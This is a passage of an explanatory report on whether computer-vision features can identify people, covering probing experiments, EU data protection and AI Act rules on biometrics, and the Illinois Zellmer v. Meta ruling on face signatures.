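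The baseline also depends on how carefully researchers fit the probe, including how they set its penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the untrained network scored 0.33. Choosing the penalty separately for each network raised the untrained network's score to 0.66 and hardly changed the trained network's.

The result for faces comes from drawings of a single smiley face that varied in 15 ways. The untrained network scored above 0.85 on the face's position, size and skin colour, about as well as the trained one. On eye colour and the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, it scored at most 0.23, and mostly near zero, while the trained network scored between 0.67 and 0.99. Coarse traits like size and skin colour might be enough to separate a few night-shift workers. Telling similar faces apart depends on finer details, and only the trained network scored well on those in this test.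 The drawings were simple, though, and nobody tested whether the features could identify a real person.

### How prominent the information is

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three more tests to distinguish a network that is organised around certain properties from one where a probe can merely extract them.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the features f from the known properties z:

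R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

E is the average over pictures, and W and μ give the best linear prediction. The fraction is the share of the features' variation that the properties do not explain. When the property is a person's name, the best prediction is that person's average features, so R²_rev is the share of the variation that lies between people.

Suppose one feature is 0.9 in bright light and 0.1 in dim light, with each kind of light occurring half the time. A second feature is 0.1 for Anna and −0.1 for Ben, who appear equally often in either light. The variances are 0.16 and 0.01, so identity accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.17, and its R²_rev is about 0.06. A linear probe would still identify the person correctly every time.

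Even a perfectly represented property cannot explain more of the features' variation than lies along their most variable direction. In this example, that ceiling is 0.16/0.17, or 0.94. For r independent properties, the ceiling is the share of variation along the r most variable directions. Dividing R²_rev by the ceiling makes different networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures whether the properties dominate those r directions. It is calculated by rescaling the directions to equal variance and averaging the share of each direction's variance that the properties predict. In the example, the most variable direction is lighting, which carries no information about the person, so the score is zero.

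The third test is transfer, in which a probe trained on one visual style is tested on another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in an underwater style and a Wild West style. When the style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. But an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.27.

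They also tested 20,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA, using 40 yes-or-no attributes of each picture. Each cell gives the trained network's score, then the average of five untrained copies:

| Features | Linear probe R² | R²_rev | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, summary vector | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| DINOv3, average over the picture | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.02 |
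| CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.03 |

The results on photographs were similar to those on the cartoon scenes, where trained DINOv3 reached 0.35 of the ceiling and the untrained copy reached 0.05. The gap between the trained and untrained networks' probe scores on photographs may be too large, because these probes used the fixed penalty that had halved the untrained network's score on the cartoons. The attributes are also not identities, and some, such as smiling, change between pictures of the same person.

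Low reverse predictivity for identity suggests that matching by distance will work badly, but a trained probe could still identify people, as the lighting example shows.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe shows that information is present at some layer, but later layers may ignore it. To find out, researchers change the features and watch the output. If t is a direction of length 1 that a probe has found, they can remove it or push the features along it:

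z′ = z − (z·t)t  or  z′ = z + αt

In the lighting example, t = (0, 1) separates Anna from Ben. Removing t changes Anna's features from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0). If the detector's head gives the second feature no weight, its boxes stay the same, so the detector does not use the identity information its features encode.

Nolting and colleagues did such an experiment on a model trained to re-identify gorillas. They had 45,232 pictures of 132 animals, and the model's training included no labels for sex. A linear probe could nevertheless tell the sex of new gorillas with an AUC of 0.91. They then tested whether sex affected the model's matches:

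1. Take a picture of a gorilla and run it through the first part of the network.
2. Add the probe's direction to the features, with α = 16, to push them towards the opposite sex.
3. Run the rest of the network to get the embedding.
4. Find the five most similar pictures of other gorillas, and record which animal appears most often.

For 24% of the pictures, the closest match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Pushes of the same strength in random directions did this for less than 4%. A very strong push can produce embeddings unlike those of any real picture, but a check found this in less than 1% of cases.

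The age probe scored almost as well, with an AUC of 0.89, but pushing the features along its direction had little effect until many embeddings became abnormal. Two probes with similar scores can therefore have directions that affect the output very differently.

The experiment shows that sex influences which other gorillas the model rates as similar, but not that the model needs information about sex to recognize an individual. Nolting and colleagues left out pictures of the same gorilla because these were so close together that the push could not have changed the match. The re-ID training did not create the information about sex, since a probe predicted sex about as well from DINOv3 before that training.

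An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has an effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) studied a language model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When the names were moved to the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. Probes could extract the names from the first layer onwards, but the model relied on them mainly in the middle layers. Blocking its access to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced the share of answers that followed the misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Removing a single probe direction had no effect, but it also changed the features less than a random edit did, so the model might still have been using the names through other directions.

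For a person detector, such a test would help the developer more than the people on camera. If removing the directions that distinguish one person from another leaves the detector's boxes unchanged, the developer can remove those directions before storing or sending the features. Until they are removed, an attacker with the features can extract identity whether or not the detector uses it.

### How the earlier results change

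The experiments in earlier sections used different baselines, so they support different conclusions about training:

| Experiment | Compared with | Conclusion about training |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov, gender classifier | Guessing | The contribution of gender training is unknown |
| Schwartz and colleagues, expression network | Pixels, an untrained network and a land-use network | Training helped, but did not have to involve faces |
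| Nguyen and colleagues, object search | CLIP before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on objects improved the matching of people |
| Shuai and colleagues, person detector | The network before detection training | Detection training made matching by distance worse |
| Loesch and colleagues, re-ID branch | Less detection training | More detection training made identity easier to extract |
| Dobs and colleagues, face networks | Object training with face detection | The human-like effects required training to tell faces apart |

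A linear probe on Schwartz and colleagues' untrained network identified people about four times as often as chance, even from a new camera angle. This result most changes how to read Song and Shmatikov's attack, since an untrained copy of their gender classifier might also have let the attack beat guessing by a wide margin. Their re-purposing experiment is better evidence that gender training contributed, because it compared the trained layers with a network that started from random weights.

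Nguyen and colleagues isolated what fine-tuning added by comparing their model with the original CLIP, but they had no untrained baseline. Loesch and colleagues had none either, and their re-ID branch was large enough to learn a lot by itself.

### Why an attacker can ignore the baseline

A random-network baseline measures what training added, but it doesn't establish whether privacy is safe, because someone can use features to identify people whether or not the network learned them in training. Suppose a probe on an untrained copy of the counter's network could recognize six of the eight night-shift workers, and a probe on the trained network could recognize seven. Training would account for only one of them, but the employer could still recognize seven.

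If the baseline is high, random weights preserve enough information to identify people. Different training data or labels will not remove that information unless the training actively suppresses it. The developer would have to censor the features, make them much smaller or avoid keeping them.

The comparison with pixels matters more in practice. If the operator keeps the video, features that are no better than pixels for identifying people add little risk. If the operator deletes the video and stores only the features, the risk depends on how accurately someone can identify people from those features.

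Shortcuts also matter to an attacker, because a probe that recognizes a person by their desk stops working when that person changes desks. Tests on footage from other days and cameras, with the person in different clothes, measure the risk much better than a high score on footage from one evening.

A failed linear probe gives little assurance that identity cannot be recovered. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that features can contain a lot of information in a form that simple predictors cannot use. For example, if two features always have the same sign for Anna and opposite signs for Ben, an attacker could tell them apart every time by multiplying the features and checking the sign of the result.

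## How European law separates detecting from identifying

A probe can show that someone could identify people from a detector's features, which matters a great deal under some European rules and is irrelevant under others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) governs handling by police and prosecutors. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Under its Article 2, it leaves the other two laws unaffected (text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

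The strictest rules in all three laws depend mainly on whether an operator intends to identify people. A visitor counter therefore falls outside them, even if an employer could use its features to recognize individual night-shift workers. The ordinary rules on personal data still apply to it.

### Personal data and biometric data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends partly on cost, time and available technology.

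Video surveillance nearly always counts as processing personal data. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2007 opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities stated that a surveillance system as a whole processes data about identifiable people, even if the operator cannot identify some of them. They also cite the legal scholars Luca Tosoni and Lee Bygrave, who argue that filming someone counts as processing personal data, however briefly and for whatever purpose it is done.

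Biometric data are a narrower category. Article 4(14) of the GDPR and Article 3(13) of the LED set the same three conditions:

1. The data result from "specific technical processing".
2. They relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, DNA or a way of walking.
3. They "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

A photograph of Anna is personal data, but it is not biometric data just because it shows her face. An embedding that a face recognition model computes from the photograph meets all three conditions for biometric data. The third condition is that the data would allow her to be uniquely identified, so a successful identity probe is relevant evidence.

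Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 10 of the LED permits the police to do this only where strictly necessary. A company can therefore hold data that would allow identification without falling under Article 9, as long as it neither uses nor intends to use them to identify anyone. "Having yes, using no?", a 2018 article by the legal scholar Els Kindt, discusses this problem.

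### A wider definition in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of biometric data, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, keeps the first two conditions and drops the third. The European Commission explains in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that the third was dropped because the Act also covers systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identification, such as inferring emotions from a face. Under the Act, data count as biometric because of how a system produced them and what they describe, whether or not they could identify anyone.

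This definition is broad, but having biometric data triggers few duties by itself. The Act's biometric rules apply to particular uses, two of which are relevant here.

Biometric identification means automatically recognizing human features to establish who someone is, by comparing their biometric data with data about individuals in a database. It is remote when people take no active part, typically because the system works at a distance. Under the *Draft Guidelines*, people take an active part if they deliberately step up to a sensor, but not merely because a notice is posted on the wall. Consent does not affect whether a system counts as biometric identification, according to a recital on the Future of Life Institute's site.

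Verification, which confirms that someone is who they claim to be, is exempt. In the Commission's example, a border gate performs verification if it compares a traveller's face only with the picture in the passport chip, but remote biometric identification if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The model and the traveller's features could be the same in both cases.

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. Article 5 bans systems that do this to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers categorisation by other sensitive or protected characteristics. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of border cameras that infer age and gender from faces. This is not high-risk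 categorisation, because neither attribute is sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR.

Article 5 also bans the police from using remote biometric identification in real time in public places. It makes exceptions for finding certain crime victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Annex III classifies most other remote biometric identification as high-risk, including private use and searches of recorded footage.

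| Legal category | What decides it | Does a successful identity probe matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data (GDPR, LED) | Whether someone could identify the person | Yes |
| Biometric data (GDPR, LED) | Whether the data allow or confirm unique identification | Yes |
| Restricted biometric processing (GDPR Art. 9, LED Art. 10) | The purpose of uniquely identifying someone | Only if the operator also has that purpose |
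| Biometric data (AI Act) | How a system produced the data and what they describe | No |
| Biometric categorisation (AI Act) | The purpose of sorting people by their biometric data | No |
| Remote biometric identification (AI Act) | The purpose of identifying people, and comparison with a database | Not by itself |

### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). None of these changes affects what counts as biometric data.

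The original prohibitions, including the one on real-time identification by police, have applied since February 2025. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's guidelines on those uses were still a draft in May 2026.

In a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, the Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. A company that stored feature vectors without names could then have argued that the GDPR did not cover them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the data protection authorities objected because the definition should state what personal data is, rather than what it is not. The authorities also opposed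 letting the Commission decide when data with the names removed stop being personal.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, so the GDPR's current definitions remain in force.

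According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal also includes a new exception to Article 9 for biometric authentication under the user's sole control. This could help someone who unlocks an app with a face template kept on their own phone, but it would not help the operator of a surveillance camera.

### Guidance on cameras and guidance on models

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has issued guidance on video surveillance and AI models. Its Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices include the example of a shop that chooses advertisements by customers' age and gender. If the system only classifies customers, without creating biometric templates to identify them, Article 9 does not apply. A template is a stored set of measurements or features taken from, for example, a face. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the Board limits this exception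 to systems that do not process other kinds of sensitive data.

This shop could use Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier. The classifier's features can identify individuals, but if the shop used only the gender label and discarded the features, it would be in the position the Board described and outside Article 9.

The Board took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024, on when a developer may treat an AI model as anonymous. The chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, whether directly from the model or through queries. This applies even to a model not designed to produce personal information, so a developer cannot rely on the model's purpose alone. The Board's list of relevant evidence includes tests of resistance to membership inference and to reconstruction of training data.

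The two documents concern different legal questions. The shop already processes personal data when it films its customers, so the only question is whether the stricter rules of Article 9 also apply, which depends on the purpose of the processing. The opinion concerns whether a trained model contains personal data. That depends on what someone could extract by any reasonably likely means, including someone who obtains the model later and has different intentions, so answering the question requires testing the model.

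Ali and colleagues' redactor would probably fail such a test, since its response times revealed which passwords were in its training data. The object-search model that Nguyen and colleagues trained from scratch would probably pass, because nobody in its training pictures was labelled as a person, but it could still find people again within video clips. Because the opinion protects people in the training data, a model can count as anonymous and still be good at recognizing everyone else.

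Nguyen and colleagues note that anyone who runs such a model on footage of people must still comply with data protection law, because the footage itself is personal data. But neither the shop test nor the anonymity test would show whether a visitor counter's features can be used to tell visitors apart.

### Whether clothing and body shape are biometric

Re-ID models raise a harder problem because they often match people by soft biometrics, which are traits that would not identify anyone on their own. These include hair colour, skin tone, scars and body shape, and some lists add clothes and accessories.

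Nguyen and colleagues conclude that re-ID is unlikely to count as biometric identification under the LED. They accept that the procedure looks biometric, because the system turns a suspect's photograph into something like a template and compares it with the people in the footage. But they doubt that re-ID meets the other two conditions. Surveillance pictures often have too little detail to show distinctive bodily features, and the traits they do show are neither stable nor unique. It is also often unclear whether a network matched two pictures by body shape or by a coat.

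They also argue, on practical grounds, that if a combination of clothes, accessories and body shape were enough for biometric identification, any AI search for a person's image would qualify, and the line between biometric data and other personal data would blur. But they find the outcome unsatisfactory because it leaves a legal grey area around systems that can single people out. They ask how accurate such a system must become before the law treats it as biometric.

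The Commission has since taken a similar position on clothing. According to the *Draft Guidelines*, following a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket does not involve biometric data. The Commission's web page goes further and excludes from the high-risk rules police tracking of a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline, provided the software does not extract or match biometric features.

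The Board's own video guidelines provide the strongest support for the opposite view. If a shopping centre uses physical characteristics to detect when a visitor comes back and tracks that visitor between advertising screens, the Board considers this biometric identification from the start, even if the operator does not know the visitor's name. In its draft, the Commission also gives identity a wider meaning than civil identity and lists height, frame, hair colour and gait among the traits that can identify a suspect in combination with a face.

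Much of this disagreement depends on which features a particular model uses. Nguyen and colleagues' models could match people fairly well by upper clothing alone, which supports their view of those models. Their argument is weaker for re-ID models that still work after people change clothes. The system that Zhang and colleagues tested did fairly well on one benchmark with clothing changes, so it probably relied considerably on the body, face or hair.

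The argument from stability is also weaker under the AI Act, whose definition of biometric data does not require unique identification. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, which still had that requirement. Under the final wording, a network's measurement of someone's body outline could well be data from technical processing of a physical characteristic, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's example of the fleeing suspect. The police in that example might still be outside the rules on remote identification, but the better reason would be that they did not compare the suspect with a reference database.

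Even if re-ID is not biometric, it can still reveal sensitive information. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a person whom cameras repeatedly record entering a religious or political building. They think Article 11 of the LED, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, usually would not apply, because investigators check a match against other evidence before acting on it.

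### France's cameras for the 2024 Olympics

France wrote the distinction between detecting and identifying into a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Article 10 of Law 2023-380, of 19 May 2023, allowed software to analyse live images from surveillance cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law allowed this as a trial until 31 March 2025.

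A government decree listed what the software could detect:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle moving against the flow of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a restricted area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The law prohibited biometric identification, facial recognition and any processing of biometric data. It also prohibited the software from automatically linking its results to other personal data, and required a person to decide how to respond to an alert.

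Some of these tasks, such as detecting a fire or an overcrowded platform, need only a single picture and no information about individuals. To detect a person walking against the flow, software normally has to link that person's position from one frame to the next, as a visitor counter does. It could do this using only the positions of bounding boxes or by comparing appearance features. The alert would be the same either way, so the list of permitted alerts does not show which method a supplier used.

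The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net argued that the ban on biometric data contradicted the rest of the law, because software that picks people out of a crowd and analyses their bodies and movements already processes biometric data. In 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had distinguished cameras that use such software from biometric recognition because they do not aim to identify people uniquely by their physical characteristics, but it warned that they could lead to widespread surveillance.

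Under the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the critics would have to show that the data allow unique identification, and the position of a person lying on the ground does not. Their argument is stronger under the AI Act's definition, which the EU adopted a year after the French law. But even if the data are biometric, the cameras would perform remote biometric identification only if they compared people with a database to identify them.

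An official committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a member of France's highest administrative court, evaluated the trial in a report published in January 2025. It found that the software's performance varied widely by task and location. The software was better at detecting people in restricted areas than at detecting abandoned objects. These results concern the quality of the alerts, so they do not settle the dispute over what the software computed to produce them.

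Critics had also warned that the trial would become permanent. In March 2025, Parliament voted to extend it to 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension the following month because it was too loosely related to the original bill, and did not rule on the surveillance itself. The government then proposed extending the trial to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

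### A counter, a tracker and a store of features

The table applies the rules to three systems that a shop might run with an ordinary colour camera. Several answers are interpretations that no court has tested.

| | People counter | Tracker with re-ID switched on | Store of detector features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data under the GDPR | Yes for the video, usually not for the totals | Yes | Probably |
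| Biometric data under the GDPR | Probably not | Unclear | Depends on what the features would allow |
| Article 9 of the GDPR | No | Probably not for gaps of seconds, possibly for return visits | Probably not until someone intends to identify people |
| Remote biometric identification under the AI Act | No | Probably not | Not until someone searches it to identify people |

**People counter.** The European Commission gives the similar example of thermal cameras that count passengers or show which train seats are free. It says these are not high-risk because their only purpose is to detect that people are present and they do not rely on biometric data. The second reason less clearly applies to a colour camera, whose detector computes many features from people's bodies and faces. But the first reason is enough, because a system counts as remote biometric identification only if its purpose is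 to identify people.

The Commission also excludes from the high-risk rules any system whose sole purpose is to anonymise personal data. A tool that finds faces to blur them is therefore excluded, even if its features contain identity information. Its developer must still consider Opinion 28/2024 if the training data included real people.

When switched on in a visitor counter, the Ultralytics tracker's re-ID option is meant to avoid counting someone twice after a short absence from view. The Board's shopping centre example is about people who leave and return, not visitors who stay inside and pass behind a pillar.

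The case changes if the shop keeps Anna's vector for a week to recognize her on her next visit, because the shop then has the purpose the Board described. It could argue that the vector identifies people too unreliably to be biometric data, and Shuai and colleagues' low scores for a detector's raw features would support that argument. The shop would lose this defence if it trained a better matching model on the same features.

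The *Draft Guidelines* on the AI Act allow a reference database to contain a single individual, so the number of people in the tracker's memory does not determine whether it performs remote biometric identification. In a more relevant example from the Commission, police group and track people within footage from one crime scene. This is not yet remote biometric identification, even if the software compares faces, because the police do not match anyone against an external database. A tracker that compares people only within one shop's video is in a similar position.

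Suppose the shop deletes its video but keeps the features the detector computed for each person it found, with the time of each visit. These features are probably personal data, since someone with labelled pictures could link at least some of them to known people.

Whether stored features are also biometric data may depend on which layer they come from. Early-layer features can allow someone to reconstruct the picture, so storing them resembles storing photographs, which are not automatically biometric data. Later-layer features may be of little use for direct comparison, but a re-ID branch trained on thousands of labelled people, like the one Loesch and colleagues built, can extract much more identity information from them. A large retailer might have the means to train such a branch, but a corner shop probably would not.

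Article 9 would probably not apply while the shop kept the features only to improve its counting. If the police later searched the collection of features for a suspect, it could become a reference database. The Commission's draft accepts that a private company's voice database can serve as one, and a collection of body or face features is not obviously different. A thief who copied the collection could also use it to identify people, even though the shop never intended to.

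Until someone searches the stored features, the main protection is the GDPR's general duty to keep no more personal data than the purpose requires. A shop that counts visitors does not need a person's features after updating the total, so it would struggle to justify keeping them.

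## An American ruling on face data that "cannot identify"

The strictest European rules depend mainly on an operator's purpose. An Illinois law from 2008 instead makes companies liable for collecting certain face data without consent, whatever their purpose. In June 2024, a federal appeals court in California narrowed that law in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) wrote for a three-judge panel that Facebook had not collected biometric data from a man who never used the site, because the numbers Facebook computed from his face could not identify him.

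The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Facebook had not set up its system to identify him. Facebook computed the numbers to match faces, and nobody showed the court how well people could be told apart using them.

### The Illinois Act

Under the Biometric Information Privacy Act, before a company collects biometric data, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) traces the law to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a payments company that had stored thousands of shoppers' fingerprints.

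The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The definition excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A second category, biometric information, covers anything based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual".

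The Act's list does not include clothing, body shape or gait, so the object-search models that matched people by their upper clothing would probably fall outside the Act, however accurate they became. The Act also exempts state and local government agencies. It covers a shop's visitor counter only if the way the detector processes faces counts as scanning their geometry.

### From an uploaded photograph to a suggested tag

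Clayton Zellmer's friends uploaded photographs of him to Facebook, which then ran a feature called Tag Suggestions. It proposed names for the people in a picture, in four stages:

1. **Detection.** The software looked for faces and cropped each one it found.
2. **Alignment.** It centred and scaled the crop and turned the face to the front. If this failed, the process stopped.
3. **Representation.** It turned the aligned crop into a "face signature", a string of numbers.
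4. **Classification.** It compared the signature with stored face templates, then deleted the signature whether or not it matched.

Only Facebook users had templates. The software compared each signature only with the templates of users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the person uploading the picture. Although Facebook computed signatures of Zellmer, it therefore had no template of him to compare them with.

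### How the court reached its decision

The trial judge had ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, because it could not realistically get consent from every stranger in its users' photographs. Nelson rejected that reasoning. The Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers strangers too. Meta won on a different argument:

1. The Act covers only data that can identify a person.
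2. The face signatures of people who are not users cannot identify them.
3. The Act therefore does not cover those signatures.

Zellmer disputed the first premise. He argued that every scan of face geometry should count as a biometric identifier because the definition of that term, unlike the definition of biometric information, does not mention identifying someone. Nelson relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier", which is something that identifies. The US Supreme Court had also considered the ordinary meaning of a defined term in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It held that a woman who used irritant chemicals against her husband's mistress had not used a chemical weapon, although the statute defined that term very broadly. Nelson added that everything on the Illinois list is unique to a person.

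That last point could also help Zellmer. If legislators listed face scans because they are unique, they may have wanted courts to treat every such scan as an identifier without further proof. Ferrero cites two federal judges in Illinois who refused in 2024 to require that the data be able to identify someone. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) points out that the California-based court is not the leading authority on Illinois law, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still reject its reading.

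Even on Nelson's reading, the law covers a company that can identify people but chooses not to. He approved of the earlier ruling in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, where the judge rejected Apple's defence that it did not use its face scans to identify anyone. Meta therefore had to show that it could not identify Zellmer.

Its evidence was a declaration by Gary McCoy, a product manager. He stated that the numbers in a signature do not correspond to features such as the eyes or nose, or to the distances between them. He also said that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers, that Facebook did not store them, and that non-users remained anonymous to the company.

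Zellmer replied that a signature could predict a person's age and gender, that the system marked his face as "recognizable", and that it recorded where the face was in the picture. Nelson answered that gender only halves the number of candidates and age does not identify anyone either. The system had matched Zellmer to a woman. The "recognizable" mark meant only that the picture contained a face fit for the next stage, and the coordinates gave only the face's position and size.

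The trial judge had thought there was a genuine dispute over whether signatures could identify people. Nelson found none, because Zellmer had not produced specific facts to contradict McCoy. He limited the conclusion to "the record before us", so the ruling depends partly on the evidence Zellmer's lawyers presented.

### Whether the signatures could identify anyone

McCoy's description would fit most face recognition embeddings. Their individual numbers don't represent a nose or a chin either, but the whole vector can still distinguish one person from another. Matching also doesn't require reverse-engineering the vector, although researchers have since reconstructed recognizable faces from such embeddings. Facebook's fourth stage recognized users by comparing numbers.

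Nelson was right that gender and age rarely identify anyone in a large population. Two genders and 100 possible ages make at most 200 groups, or 5,000 people per group on average in a city of a million. Among eight night-shift workers, though, gender and age might well be enough. A signature may also reveal more than gender and age. For example, an attacker could use the features of Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier to identify people far more often than by knowing their gender alone.

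What a signature can reveal depends on what its holder can compare it with. Suppose Ben does not use Facebook, and a friend uploads a photograph of him on Monday:

| What Meta has besides Monday's signature | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| Templates of the friend's connected users | Ben is probably none of them |
| A signature from an earlier photograph of Ben | The same man is in both photographs |
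| A signature from a photograph captioned with Ben's name | His name, if the match is correct |

The first row describes Tag Suggestions as the court understood it. The other two would have required Meta to keep signatures or compute new ones, but Monday's signature is the same in all three. "Cannot identify" was therefore true of Meta's system as it ran, but probably false of the signature. Meta lacked a template of Zellmer because it had chosen not to make templates of non-users, so the difference between Apple and Meta is also smaller than it looks.

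Meta still has a good argument. If a court counted everything a company could do after redesigning its product, almost any data about a face would qualify as identifying. The Act mainly addresses the risk of data theft, because people cannot replace their faces or fingerprints. A signature that exists for a fraction of a second, with no name attached, is very hard to steal, and someone who copied all of Meta's stored templates would have found nothing about Zellmer.

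But this argument bears more on whether Meta ever "collected" the data than on whether the data could identify him, and Nelson left the question of collection open in a footnote. If he had decided the case on deletion, the ruling would not help a company that keeps its signatures. Deletion also limited Meta less than it limited a thief, because as long as Facebook kept the photograph, it could run the same model again and get the same signature. Keeping the photograph did not violate the Act, which excludes photographs.

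### Who must be able to identify the person

Later courts have had to decide whose ability to identify people matters. Ferrero finds that the first courts to cite the ruling all required the company collecting the data to be able to identify people itself, and in practice looked for a link to a name or contact details. Such a link also mattered in an earlier case against the pharmacy chain CVS, which scanned faces for passport photographs. The judge first dismissed the complaint, then accepted a new version in which the customers added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the shop.

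The same test helped delivery drivers who sued Arlo, a maker of home security cameras. Arlo said it could not work out their names, but the judge let the case continue because the drivers had alleged that Arlo could identify people from its scans.

Under this test, a company could link Ben's visits on Monday and Tuesday and remain outside the Act as long as it did not know who he was. Ferrero argues that the Act should apply if anyone could identify the person, because a company can sell or lose its data and data brokers can supply the missing names. That rule would be hard to apply, since a company cannot know what data everyone else holds. Ferrero still accepts the result in Zellmer's case, reasoning that nobody could have identified him from a signature. That seems too generous to Meta, because anyone with the signature, the same model and a captioned photograph could have tried.

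### Products said only to detect faces

A few days before the Zellmer ruling, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against X, the social media company. X used software called PhotoDNA to turn uploaded pictures into short codes called hashes and scan for nudity and related content. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, the judge held that the plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes identified the people in the pictures. The technical case for this result is stronger than in Zellmer, because a copy detector is meant to match copies of the same picture, not different pictures of the same person. But that purpose doesn't prove that the hashes can't identify people, since SSCD, a different copy-detection model that George and colleagues tested, matched photographs of the same person far more often than chance.

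Meta did less well with the filters in its Messenger apps, which add things like rabbit ears to a face on video. It argued that the software only estimated where the parts of a face were. *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the decision, in which the judge found such an estimate "intrinsically unique" to a person and plausibly usable to identify them. She reasoned that the filter would otherwise put the ears in the wrong place, such as on a person's forehead.

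This is too much to infer from a filter placing ears accurately. The software has to locate the face in each frame, and the positions change whenever the person turns or leans forward, so they can be unique to a frame without being stable for a person. Someone might correct for the movement and compare the proportions of the face, but they would have to measure how often that picks out the right person. The judge was only deciding whether the case could proceed, and later rulings have not addressed the point. In February 2026 she refused to apply California law in place of the Illinois Act (Swift, *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*, 2026), and in May she let Meta seek an appeal (Beecher Local, *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters*, 2026).

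Shops that let customers try on make-up by video face the same dispute. MAC Cosmetics argued that a customer had not plausibly alleged that it could identify her from the scans, according to Personal Care Insights' *MAC lawsuit highlights privacy risks in AI beauty tools, says expert*. In June 2026 a judge disagreed and let her suit continue (Wood, 2026, *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit*). Judges have dismissed some such suits at this early stage and let others continue, according to defence lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

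Cameras that monitor truck drivers for closed eyes, phones and cigarettes are closer to a pure detector. Drivers sued one supplier, Omnitracs, but dropped the case before any ruling on the merits. Ferrero thinks Omnitracs should have won, because its software resembled object detection and did not appear able to identify specific drivers. That judgment is based on the product's output, but Schwartz and colleagues' network output only facial expressions, and a probe could still identify people from its features.

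Another supplier, Lytx, maintained that its cameras detect "driving behaviors, not the identity of a driver", according to CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit*. Lytx settled, so no court ruled on the claim. It has since added a setting that turns off in-cab detection when a truck enters Illinois.

### Control instead of identification

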